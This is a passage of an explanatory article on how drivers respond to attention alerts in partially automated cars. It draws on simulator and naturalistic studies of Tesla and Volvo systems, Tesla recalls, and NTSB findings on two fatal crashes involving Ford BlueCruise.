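In *Strategic Mitigation of Agent Inattention in Drivers with Open-Quantum Cognition Models*, Zhang, Nadendla and colleagues (2021) doubt that people choose this way. They cite experiments in which people break the rules of standard decision theory. One rule they break implies that if you would stop when you knew the road was dangerous, and also when you knew it was safe, you should stop when you don't know which it is.

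Their proposal treats the alert as a game. The car chooses whether to alert the driver, and the driver chooses whether to stop or continue. Neither knows for certain whether the road is safe. The car maximises its expected payoff, but the driver follows a "quantum cognition" model, which borrows the mathematics of quantum physics to represent a person who has not settled on a choice. One part of the model measures how well the driver distinguishes good options from bad ones:

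weight given to an option = (its utility)^λ / sum of (each option's utility)^λ

Suppose stopping has a utility of 3 and continuing has a utility of 1. If λ is 0, the driver gives both options equal weight. Stopping gets 75% of the weight if λ is 1 and 90% if λ is 2. A second parameter, α, represents attentiveness and affects how quickly the driver reaches a decision.

The researchers then looked for equilibria, in which the car's action is best given the driver's response and the driver responds as the model predicts. A car that ignored the driver would give an alert whenever the chance of danger was above 50%. The car in the game gave an alert above about 30% if the driver leaned towards thinking the road was dangerous, and above about 48% if the driver leaned towards thinking it was safe.

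That seems backwards, because the driver who wrongly believes the road is safe needs the alert more. The borders depend on payoffs that Zhang, Nadendla and colleagues chose for illustration, so they are not a recommendation for real cars. Still, the value of an alert depends on what the driver will do with it. In the cost rule, *B* is small for a driver who will ignore the alert or who was going to stop anyway.

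All the results are numerical, and the researchers did not fit the model to any driver's behaviour. A simpler model based on how often people obey alerts might predict their responses just as well. The game also covers only one decision, so it cannot represent a driver who stops trusting alerts after several false ones.

### What false alarms do to drivers

Swedish researchers have studied this loss of faith using alerts that tell drivers to make way for an ambulance or police car. The alerts rely on the emergency vehicle's predicted route, so a driver may get one and never see the vehicle because it turned onto another road. The participants were driving manually with cruise control, but the problem also applies to automated cars.

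Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, tested 110 people in a simulator. Drivers who received true alerts moved over about 17.5 seconds after the emergency vehicle came into view, compared with 21.1 seconds for drivers without alerts. By the third event, drivers who had received only true alerts took 14.2 seconds, while those who had received at least one false alarm took 18.3. A single false alarm before the second event had made no significant difference.

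The follow-up examined whether the order matters. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, gave 80 drivers three alerts in half an hour, one of them false. Half received the false alarm first and half received it second. The researchers measured how long each driver held up the emergency vehicle:

| Order of alerts | Delay at first true alert | Delay at second true alert |
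|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.6 s | 3.6 s |
| False, true, true | 8.5 s | 4.0 s |

A false first alert added almost seven seconds to the delay when an emergency vehicle did come. One true alert reversed most of this effect, and the groups no longer differed significantly at the last event. Drivers who heard the alerts caused an average delay of 3.4 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for those who saw them on the dashboard.

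Weibull, Norell and colleagues conclude that the proportion of false alarms probably matters more than their order. Their experiment could not test this, because one in three alarms was false for every participant. They rely instead on earlier studies of collision warnings, in which drivers changed their behaviour mainly when most warnings were false. Those studies offer limited reassurance, because the base-rate problem can easily make most alerts false.

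Even a minority of false alarms may remove an alert's benefit. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed people short dashcam videos and asked them to press a key when they noticed a hazard. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and the beeps could be mistimed or missing but never false. People responded about 0.4 seconds faster when the beep came half a second before the hazard, and a beep helped even when it came a tenth of a second after the hazard.

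In the second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard, and some of those had beeps. The beeps no longer helped people detect hazards, even in the group for whom the presence or absence of a beep was correct 80% of the time. Song and Wolfe suspect that people learned to ignore the beeps because they heard at least 20 false alarms in a session. But the task had also changed, because people now had to decide whether there was a hazard at all. They were also watching the screen closely and locating hazards with about 93% accuracy, which left little room for improvement, though a beep might still have helped someone looking at a phone.

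Ignoring a bad alarm can be a sensible way to save attention. Weibull, Norell and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which people adjusted how often they responded according to how reliable the alarm was. A few responded to every alarm or to none, and said this let them concentrate on their main task. In effect, they were weighing the effort of checking against the chance of finding something wrong. But someone who has decided to ignore an alarm also ignores the rare one that matters. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a person with an automated alarm may outperform a person alone only when false alarms are fairly infrequent.

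In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, inaccurate information from the on-board assistant made some drivers comply less but had no detectable effect on their ratings of trust. A questionnaire may therefore miss alarm fatigue that would be obvious from drivers' behavior.

### Needless alerts that make sense

A driver who looks at the radio for four seconds on an empty road may get an attention reminder and find it needless, but it is not a false alarm, because the driver did look away. An alert is false if it sounds while the driver is watching the road, for example because sunglasses confused the camera. Drivers may find both alerts equally unwelcome, but only the first has an obvious explanation.

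Lees and Lee tested whether the distinction matters. They put 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a simulator, where each faced 5 dangerous events and 12 harmless ones, such as a parked car shifting position. A quarter of the drivers had no warnings. The rest received warnings for every dangerous event, but one group also received unnecessary alarms during the harmless events, and another received 12 false alarms at seemingly random moments. Only 29% of the alarms in each of these two groups signalled real danger.

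| System | Trust (1 to 5) | How often drivers braked after a needless or false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate only | 3.3 | No such alarms |
| With unnecessary alarms | 3.8 | 82% |
| With false alarms | 2.5 | 35% |

Drivers trusted the system with unnecessary alarms about as much as the accurate one, and both significantly more than the one with false alarms. The groups also responded differently to four of the dangerous events. Drivers accustomed to unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, while those accustomed to false alarms slowed less and swerved more. In the fifth event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the groups did not differ significantly.

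Under standard signal detection theory, both kinds could count as false alarms, since neither signalled a threat that required action. Lees and Lee argue that drivers also care whether they can see what caused an alarm. Drivers learn how the system works from an unnecessary alarm, and may become more alert to minor hazards. In the cost rule, *C* should therefore be lower for an alert that the driver can understand, and designers might reduce it further by showing the reason for the alert.

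Distracted drivers reacted to the four slower hazards sooner with any of the three systems than with none, even when most of the alarms were false. For a driver looking at a screen, an unreliable alarm may therefore be better than no alarm.

The drive lasted only 27 minutes, and Lees and Lee warn that people may find unnecessary alarms annoying over longer periods. They add that making an adaptive system more complex to reduce unnecessary alarms could make the remaining ones harder to understand and cause the system to miss obvious hazards, which would damage trust. If a reminder comes after three seconds of looking away on Monday and after six on Tuesday because the traffic is different, the timing may seem random to the driver even if it was right both times.

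## How drivers adapted to Tesla's attention reminders over a month

Drivers who use a car for weeks have time to learn when its alerts come and what makes them stop. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how 14 people drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. Twelve were men, the average age was 39, and none had used partial automation before. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Cameras then recorded the driver, the car's screen and the road ahead.

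The cars had Autopilot, Tesla's basic partial automation, which at the time inferred attention from the force on the steering wheel. The Model 3 also had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring, so the system could not detect whether someone moving the wheel was also looking at the road.

### From a silent message to a lockout

Autopilot's attention reminder had four steps:

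| Step | On the screen | Sound | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, flashing blue light | None | Carried on |
| 2 | Icon turned red, light flashed faster | One short tone | Carried on |
| 3 | Red icon, light flashed faster still | Two short tones | Carried on |
| 4 | Large red icon, notice that automated steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slowed down and locked the driver out |

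Designers often start with a gentle alert to avoid annoying or startling the driver, then add signals for other senses because people are more likely to respond to several at once. But a driver who is looking elsewhere may not see a silent first alert.

The sequence also adapted its timing and form to the driver's behaviour and the road, and it sometimes cut a step short. Three sequences jumped straight from the silent message to the lockout. Tesla does not publish the rules, so Mueller and colleagues could observe these jumps but not explain them. Their results therefore describe how people responded to the whole system, but cannot show whether its adaptive parts helped.

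Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the 14 drivers received 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips, or about one every three miles. About 98% ended at the silent step, after three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated and lasted 18 seconds on average, and 16 of them ended in a lockout.

### What changed between the first week and the fourth

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the silent step, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
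| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |

Silent reminders became 26% more frequent and escalations 64% less frequent. The reminders also became shorter, which seems to confirm Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that people learned to respond faster. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put a hand back on it in week 4 as in week 1.

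One explanation is that drivers learned how to clear the reminder. In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Once these drivers learned that they only had to turn the wheel slightly, they would clear the reminder sooner without being any more alert.

Over the month, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 52% of the silent reminders for which the video was clear enough to tell. These reminders were false alarms if the system was meant to detect missing hands, but some were justified if it was meant to detect inattention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message.

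Drivers also became more willing to take both hands off the wheel. Reminders that began with both hands off rose from roughly 52 per 1,000 miles to 189, while those that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142, as calculated from the rates and the shares in the table. Drivers getting better at satisfying the sensor cannot explain the rise in hands-off reminders. After a reminder ended, drivers who took both hands off again did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

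The researchers also coded what drivers did from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. For the silent reminders, the share of that time drivers spent on phones, food and other things unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points between the first and last weeks. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points too, but glances at the car's screen fell by 8. Drivers may therefore have watched the road almost as much as before, but looked at the phone or the passenger instead of the screen.

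The silent reminder appeared every few miles and itself drew drivers' eyes from the road. Drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road before it appeared, 56% while it was showing and 74% afterwards. Over a three-second reminder, that drop adds only about 0.6 seconds of looking away, in which a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 17 metres.

All of these observations come from the moments around a reminder. Mueller and colleagues did not measure distraction over whole trips, and sunglasses or darkness hid the driver's gaze in about a third of the recordings.

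### Why answering promptly went with more distraction

The car penalised drivers for failing to respond to reminders, not directly for looking away. Drivers who ignored the message eventually lost the automation, but they could avoid both that and the alarm by responding at the silent step. In an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, regular users of partial automation found reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked measures such as lockouts. Drivers therefore had reason to respond promptly and then return to their phones.

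Drivers can also come to rely on a familiar reminder. New users who look at a phone do not know how soon the car will alert them, and that uncertainty gives them a reason to look up. With experience, they can keep looking at the phone until the reminder appears.

Mueller and colleagues think drivers moved from occasional long lapses to frequent short ones. Shorter lapses could be safer, because crash risk generally rises with the length of a lapse, but frequent ones can add up to more time distracted. For example, a driver who replaces one 20-second distraction with four of 7 seconds is distracted for 28 seconds in total. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) similarly says that lapses can become so frequent that the attentive periods between them are worth little. Mueller and colleagues did not measure crashes or near-crashes, so their study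 cannot show which effect was larger.

### One driver, twelve lockouts

Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. The group triggered a silent reminder every three miles but a lockout only once every 760 miles. Lockouts are a strong measure, but they look like a good way to deal with a few persistent offenders because they rarely affect other drivers.

Weekly lockouts fell from nine to four, then two, then one, which Mueller and colleagues interpret as a sign that slowdowns and lockouts deter misuse. Lockouts fell mostly because reminders escalated less often. About a quarter of escalated reminders ended in a lockout in each of the first three weeks, and one in nine did in the fourth. Most of the events came from one person, and the study had no comparison group whose cars lacked the lockout, so deterrence is hard to separate from growing familiarity with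 the wheel sensor.

It is also uncertain whether the car locked out the right drivers at the right moments. The video showed the driver's hands in nine of the 16 cases, and in eight of those nine at least one hand was on the wheel when the reminder began. Some of these drivers may have been deeply distracted. Across all escalated sequences, drivers spent nearly half of the preceding ten seconds on something unrelated to driving, compared with about a quarter before silent reminders. Others may have been holding the wheel but unsure what they were supposed to do.

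Drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during five of the 16 trips, twice within about two seconds of a lockout. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these drivers had not seen the lockout notice or had not understood it. A driver who does not understand a lockout still cannot continue the misuse on that trip, but learns less from it.

### A comparison with ordinary driving

The Tesla study cannot show whether its drivers would have been just as distracted without automation. A companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), included that comparison. The researchers lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and used a force sensor to check that they did.

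Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automated steering engaged on more stretches of road. Group C drove after the second, which gave the hands-on-wheel reminder a clearer picture, a change from amber to red and more insistent tones. The table shows how much of their motorway driving people spent on tasks that needed both eyes and hands, such as eating or using a phone:

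| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B started out less distracted with the automation than without it, perhaps because it was new and they were watching it. By the second fortnight, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

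According to IIHS's summary, all three groups were more distracted when they used Pilot Assist. For groups A and B, this was true only in the second fortnight, when group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour and group B for 36 minutes, so the evidence is limited. Small amounts of driving can also produce very large ratios. A later correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) put the rise in hands-free driving among its ten Volvo drivers at 17-fold. Those drivers became group A, whose hands-free time with Pilot Assist totaled less than four minutes in the second fortnight.

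The evidence of distraction is firmer for group C because it covers almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. Its drivers were the most distracted despite having the most forceful reminders, but the reminders were not the only difference between the groups. The researchers had recruited group C's drivers for their heavy motorway use, and their training stressed the benefits of the automation, whereas the earlier groups heard more about its limits. The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that long exposure to roads where the system works well may have made group C complacent sooner.

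### How Tesla's monitoring has changed

Both studies used systems that checked the hands. Tesla has since changed what its cars check, largely under pressure from regulators.

In August 2021, the US regulator NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using automated steering. The investigation led to a recall of 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) concedes that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", although the company did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The recall's software update added more prominent visual alerts, extra checks when the driver switched the system on or used it away from motorways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to take responsibility. Suspension targets people like the driver with 12 lockouts, who could use the system again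 on each new trip.

NHTSA soon doubted whether the recall remedy was enough. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened a review four months later, lists 20 crashes involving updated cars. NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. When the agency tested cars with the cabin camera obscured, the warnings began the same way before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so the doubts do not concern cars that missed it.

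Electrek reported that by late 2025, Tesla's monitoring in the United States used the cabin camera to track the driver's eyes. In August 2026, China's market regulator announced a recall of 2.74 million Chinese-built cars because force on the wheel could not reliably show that a driver was looking at the road. Hilotin reports in *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs* that the remedy adds camera monitoring to the existing wheel sensor. Until then, many of those cars had relied largely on wheel force, the same kind of signal used by the Model 3s in the IIHS study.

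Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued for looser reminders. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can change lanes and obey traffic signals but is still partial automation. In November 2025, Musk told shareholders that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road". A month later, someone asked whether drivers could text while using version 14.2.1, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). The Model Y owner's manual still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot, and texting at the wheel was illegal in nearly every US state.

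Musk did not explain how the reminders would change, but a reminder that waits longer in light traffic is an adaptive alert, and the cost rule gives some support to it. If a useful warning prevents 20 units of harm on a quiet road instead of 100, and a needless warning still does 1 unit of harm, the threshold for warning rises from 1% to 1 / (20 + 1), or 4.8%.

Relaxing reminders on quiet roads depends on the car correctly detecting that the road is quiet. But under partial automation, the driver is there partly to notice what the car misses. A car that failed to detect a stopped lorry would also classify the road as clear, and would relax its reminders when the driver's attention mattered most. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over a related concern, that Full Self-Driving might fail to detect problems, or to warn drivers, in poor visibility.

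Mueller, who led the Tesla study, had a different objection. Partial automation works by supporting a driver who stays involved, Mueller told Rogelberg, so existing safety assessments no longer apply once the driver is allowed to do something else. The Volvo results are an example, because they come from people who were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel and were distracted anyway.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging the newer monitoring. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos suggest that the safeguards can fail badly, but they don't show how often this happens. European approval of Full Self-Driving did not settle the matter publicly either, because Popa's *Lawmaker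 demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (2026) points out that Tesla's fine print still required drivers to watch the road in November 2026, as version 15 was reaching its first users.

### Watching the hazard and not acting

A camera fixes the most obvious weakness of the older system, because drivers have to look at the road to avoid an alert. But they can look straight at a hazard and still fail to act.

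Victor and colleagues demonstrated this in three test-track experiments, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Participants supervised a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle for about half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

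According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers crashed because half an hour of faultless driving had led them to expect the car to deal with whatever came up. They saw the obstacle and waited for the car to respond, and by the time they realised that it would not, they had too little room left to avoid a crash. In terms of situation awareness, they perceived the object but wrongly projected what would happen next. They had heard an instruction before the drive, but everything they had seen the car do since also influenced what they expected.

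The setting may have exaggerated the effect. People on a test track may assume that the organisers would not let them hit anything solid, and many motorists would choose to drive over a rubbish bag. On the other hand, half an hour is a short time to build trust, and an owner may go months without seeing the automation make a serious mistake. Mueller and colleagues cite the experiments among their reasons for thinking that overreliance may add to the ordinary dangers of distraction.

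This is a more basic problem for attention reminders than the one in the Tesla study. Better sensors and faster escalation can make drivers look up more often, but a reminder to watch the road does not make it clear that they have to act next.

### Sharing the steering

If the problem is what drivers expect, giving them something to do throughout the drive might help. Victor and colleagues similarly argued that a car that relies on its driver should make that unmistakable and share control. Some cars already let the driver adjust the steering within the lane while the automation continues to help, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. Others stop steering support as soon as the driver turns the wheel.

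IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allowed shared steering, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot did not. Each pair included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the survey did not simply compare hands-free systems with hands-on ones.

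Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car like theirs. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. Owners then said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would hold the wheel. Those with shared steering answered differently from the others:

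| Situation | Would steer to one side | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Steady trailer | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Owners of Fords and Nissans were readier than other owners to hold the wheel only when there was something to worry about, which is when a driver needs to be ready. If they were simply more cautious people, they would probably have been readier on the clear road too. They were more willing to steer in every situation, however, which looks more like a general habit.

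Most owners believed that their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so the design seems to have influenced them through experience rather than knowledge. Mueller, who also led this study, suggests that people become reluctant to steer if they have to switch the system back on every time. If so, a system that switches off whenever the driver steers imposes a small penalty each time for behaviour that partial automation depends on.

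But the participants were at a computer, predicting what they would do. The study also compared only two makes on each side, so any other difference between the cars or their buyers could also have produced the result. A stronger test would give people the same car with and without shared steering for a month, then stage a surprise like the one Victor and colleagues used on their track.

Mueller and colleagues regard the learning in the Tesla study as neither good nor bad in itself, and think robust safeguards can turn it towards safer driving. They suggest earlier reminders, faster escalation and a sequence that adapts to each driver, based on how often the driver has triggered alerts, how far those alerts escalated and what the driver did once the alerts stopped. Using the driver's behaviour after an alert is the most promising of these ideas, because the 2020 system tolerated drivers who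 answered promptly and then looked straight back at a phone. With an adaptive sequence, those drivers would get a firmer response next time.

The evidence that safeguards changed behaviour is stronger than the evidence for shared steering because it comes from real driving rather than stated intentions. But it shows that drivers learned to keep the alerts from escalating while also becoming more distracted. Shared steering is meant for drivers whom reminders miss because they are watching the road but no longer think of themselves as driving. It can do little for someone who is asleep or absorbed in a phone, who still needs an alarm and a car that eventually stops.

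## Two fatal crashes in which Ford's driver monitoring fell short

Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes, strengthens its alerts in steps and slows the car if the driver keeps ignoring them. In early 2024, two drivers using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in separate crashes. Neither driver braked or steered, and three people died.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs both crashes, largely from data stored in the cars. The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot require them.

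### How BlueCruise monitors the driver

Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with the first version of BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways at up to 80 mph. Drivers must still watch the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes, and software assigns their gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, instrument panel or central touchscreen. The software counts drivers as looking at the road only when their gaze is in the windscreen zone.

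The car gives its first alert when the driver has looked away for five continuous seconds. This is usually a message and a chime together, but a driver who is looking at the instrument panel gets the message first and the chime three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. Looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds normally resets the five-second timer.

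### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and traffic was sparse. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane, and investigators could not establish why. A driver approaching at the Ford's speed would have had a clear view of it for about 12 seconds, and a driver farther ahead had already changed lanes to avoid it.

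The Ford alerted its driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact because he was looking away from the road. No alert was active in the last five seconds, so he must have looked up after the second one. But he then went back to the touchscreen and looked at it for four of those five seconds, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, each followed by a glance at the road of 0.4 seconds or less. The monitoring system rated him as attentive throughout. The car hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver.

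According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, the man said he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed it, because he had looked up three times in the last five seconds. But a driver who expects an empty road notices little in such short looks. The NTSB cites an experiment in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw each scene briefly missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

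The second alert came when the car was still about 267 metres from the Honda, early enough that a driver who then kept watching the road would have had several seconds to realise the Honda was not moving. The alert made this driver look up but did not keep him looking, much as drivers in the Tesla study answered reminders and went back to their phones. A system that took the first alert into account could have responded more forcefully the second time, only 21 seconds later.

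The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The data support a minimum of only 10 seconds, a third of the period, because the NTSB's lower figure includes all five seconds that led to the first alert, four of which came before that period began.

### Philadelphia

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, through roadworks with a speed limit of 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out.

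The Ford gave one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the impact. Three seconds later, the system registered that the driver's eyes were back on the road. It recorded her looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from its camera, taken two seconds before the impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The car hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and both people who had stopped there died.

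On that stretch of road, a driver at the Ford's speed could see the Elantra for about five seconds before reaching it. The Ford's driver may have had less time, because a car ahead of her may have blocked her view until it swerved around the stopped vehicles. The Ford's main recorder stored data from only the last two seconds before the crash, so investigators could not tell when that car moved out of the way.

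The NTSB estimates from a hospital test that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. A second test found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, but its effect is uncertain because the available records did not give the time of the sample. The authorities later charged the driver with DUI homicide, and Newsday reported that the case was still pending, with no trial date.

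### Distraction, alcohol, speed and automatic braking

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Repeated looks at the touchscreen | Probably a phone held in front of the road |
| Alcohol | Police saw no sign of it in the Ford driver; the Honda driver was heavily intoxicated | Ford driver well above the legal standard |
| Speed | About 5 mph over the limit | About 27 mph over the limit |
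| Automatic emergency braking | Did not activate | Did not activate |

The San Antonio crash is the clearer test of driver monitoring. The Ford driver was apparently sober, could see the Honda from a long way off and was driving only slightly over the speed limit, so distraction explains his failure to respond. The Honda driver was intoxicated, which may be why that car was stopped in the lane.

In the Philadelphia crash, the effects of alcohol and phone use are hard to separate, because a sober driver might have put the phone away, and a driver who had been drinking might have reacted too slowly even without one. The effect of speed is easier to estimate. At 45 mph, the Elantra would have been in view for 7.9 seconds instead of about five, and the NTSB concludes that the Ford's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

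BlueCruise did nothing to prevent the speeding. Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with it, they could choose to go 20 mph over the limit, which would have been 65 mph in these roadworks.

The automatic braking did not respond in either crash, but this was not a malfunction. Ford told investigators that it would not expect this generation of cameras and radar to identify a stationary vehicle confidently enough to trigger braking at motorway speed in the dark. The car's cruise control is also designed not to slow down, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden, unnecessary braking could endanger the traffic behind.

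Ford therefore accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms, so drivers had to respond to stationary vehicles themselves at high speed. The owner's manual did not mention that above 65 mph the cruise control ignored these vehicles.

From September 2029, a new US standard will require cars to brake automatically to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking at speeds of up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before hitting the obstacle if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites a study of crash data that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. Better automatic braking could therefore have saved the Honda driver even if the Ford driver had never looked up.

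### A timer that keeps starting again

The first monitoring fault was that BlueCruise timed each look away from the road separately. In the last five seconds before the crash, none of the San Antonio driver's looks at the touchscreen lasted more than 1.6 seconds, and the timer reset each time he looked up.

For example, a driver could spend a minute repeatedly looking at a phone for four seconds and then at the road for half a second. A timer that triggers an alert only after the driver looks away from the road for five seconds without a break would never go off, even though the driver would spend more than 53 seconds of that minute looking at the phone.

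The alternative is to add up the time spent looking away. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, publishes a rule of this kind. As the NTSB describes it, the system must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Time leaves the total when it becomes more than 30 seconds old, and a look at the road clears the total only if it lasts for two seconds. The table applies both methods to the invented driver:

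| Time since the start | What the driver does | Five-second timer | Accumulated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | Looks up for half a second | Reaches 4 s, then resets | 4 s |
| 8.5 s | Looks up for half a second | Reaches 4 s, then resets | 8 s |
| 11.0 s | Is looking at the phone | At 2 s | 10 s, so the car gives an alert |

It is less certain that this rule would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver had looked away for at least five seconds when the second alert sounded, and he looked away for four of the last five seconds before the impact, for a total of at least nine. Nobody knows exactly where he looked in the three seconds between. If he looked at the road for two of them in a row, the total would have returned to zero and the car would not have alerted him. If he looked away for one of them and never looked at the road for two seconds in a row, the total might have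 reached 10 only just before the collision. An earlier alert was possible if he had looked away for longer, but the surviving data cannot confirm that he had.

Shortening the timer would not have fixed the fault either. With a limit of three seconds instead of five, the second alert could have come about 10 seconds before the impact instead of 8, but the later looks at the touchscreen would still have been too short to trigger another. This driver needed something to keep his attention on the road after he had answered an alert. A running total of the time he spent looking away could do that if a short look back at the road did not reset it and the next alert were stronger.

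### A phone in front of the road

The second fault was that the camera, which sat on top of the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, could not see everything between the steering wheel and the windscreen. It could estimate the direction of the driver's gaze, but if the driver held a phone in that space, looking at the phone and looking at the road could produce the same reading.

Investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E in November 2024. They adjusted the seat and steering wheel to match the image from the Philadelphia crash and asked a man to look at several places, sometimes while holding a phone at the top of the wheel. When he looked at the phone, whether it was upright or sideways, the system classified him as looking through the windscreen. When he looked at a marker on top of the wheel without the phone there, the system correctly classified him as looking at the instruments.

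The test shows that someone could use a phone in this position for as long as they liked without an alert. It involved one person, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash, and it cannot prove that the driver was looking at her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, but they would not show app use.

A driver could also discover this by accident. If an alert sounds while they are looking at a phone in their lap, they may lift it to the top of the wheel, where they can glance past it at the road. The alerts then stop, so the driver may conclude that the new position is acceptable. This may have happened in Philadelphia, where the system registered the driver's eyes as back on the road three seconds after the alert. If so, the alert led her to move the phone but not to return her attention to the road.

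### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB asked Ford to change the monitoring in its new vehicles in three ways, and asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation:

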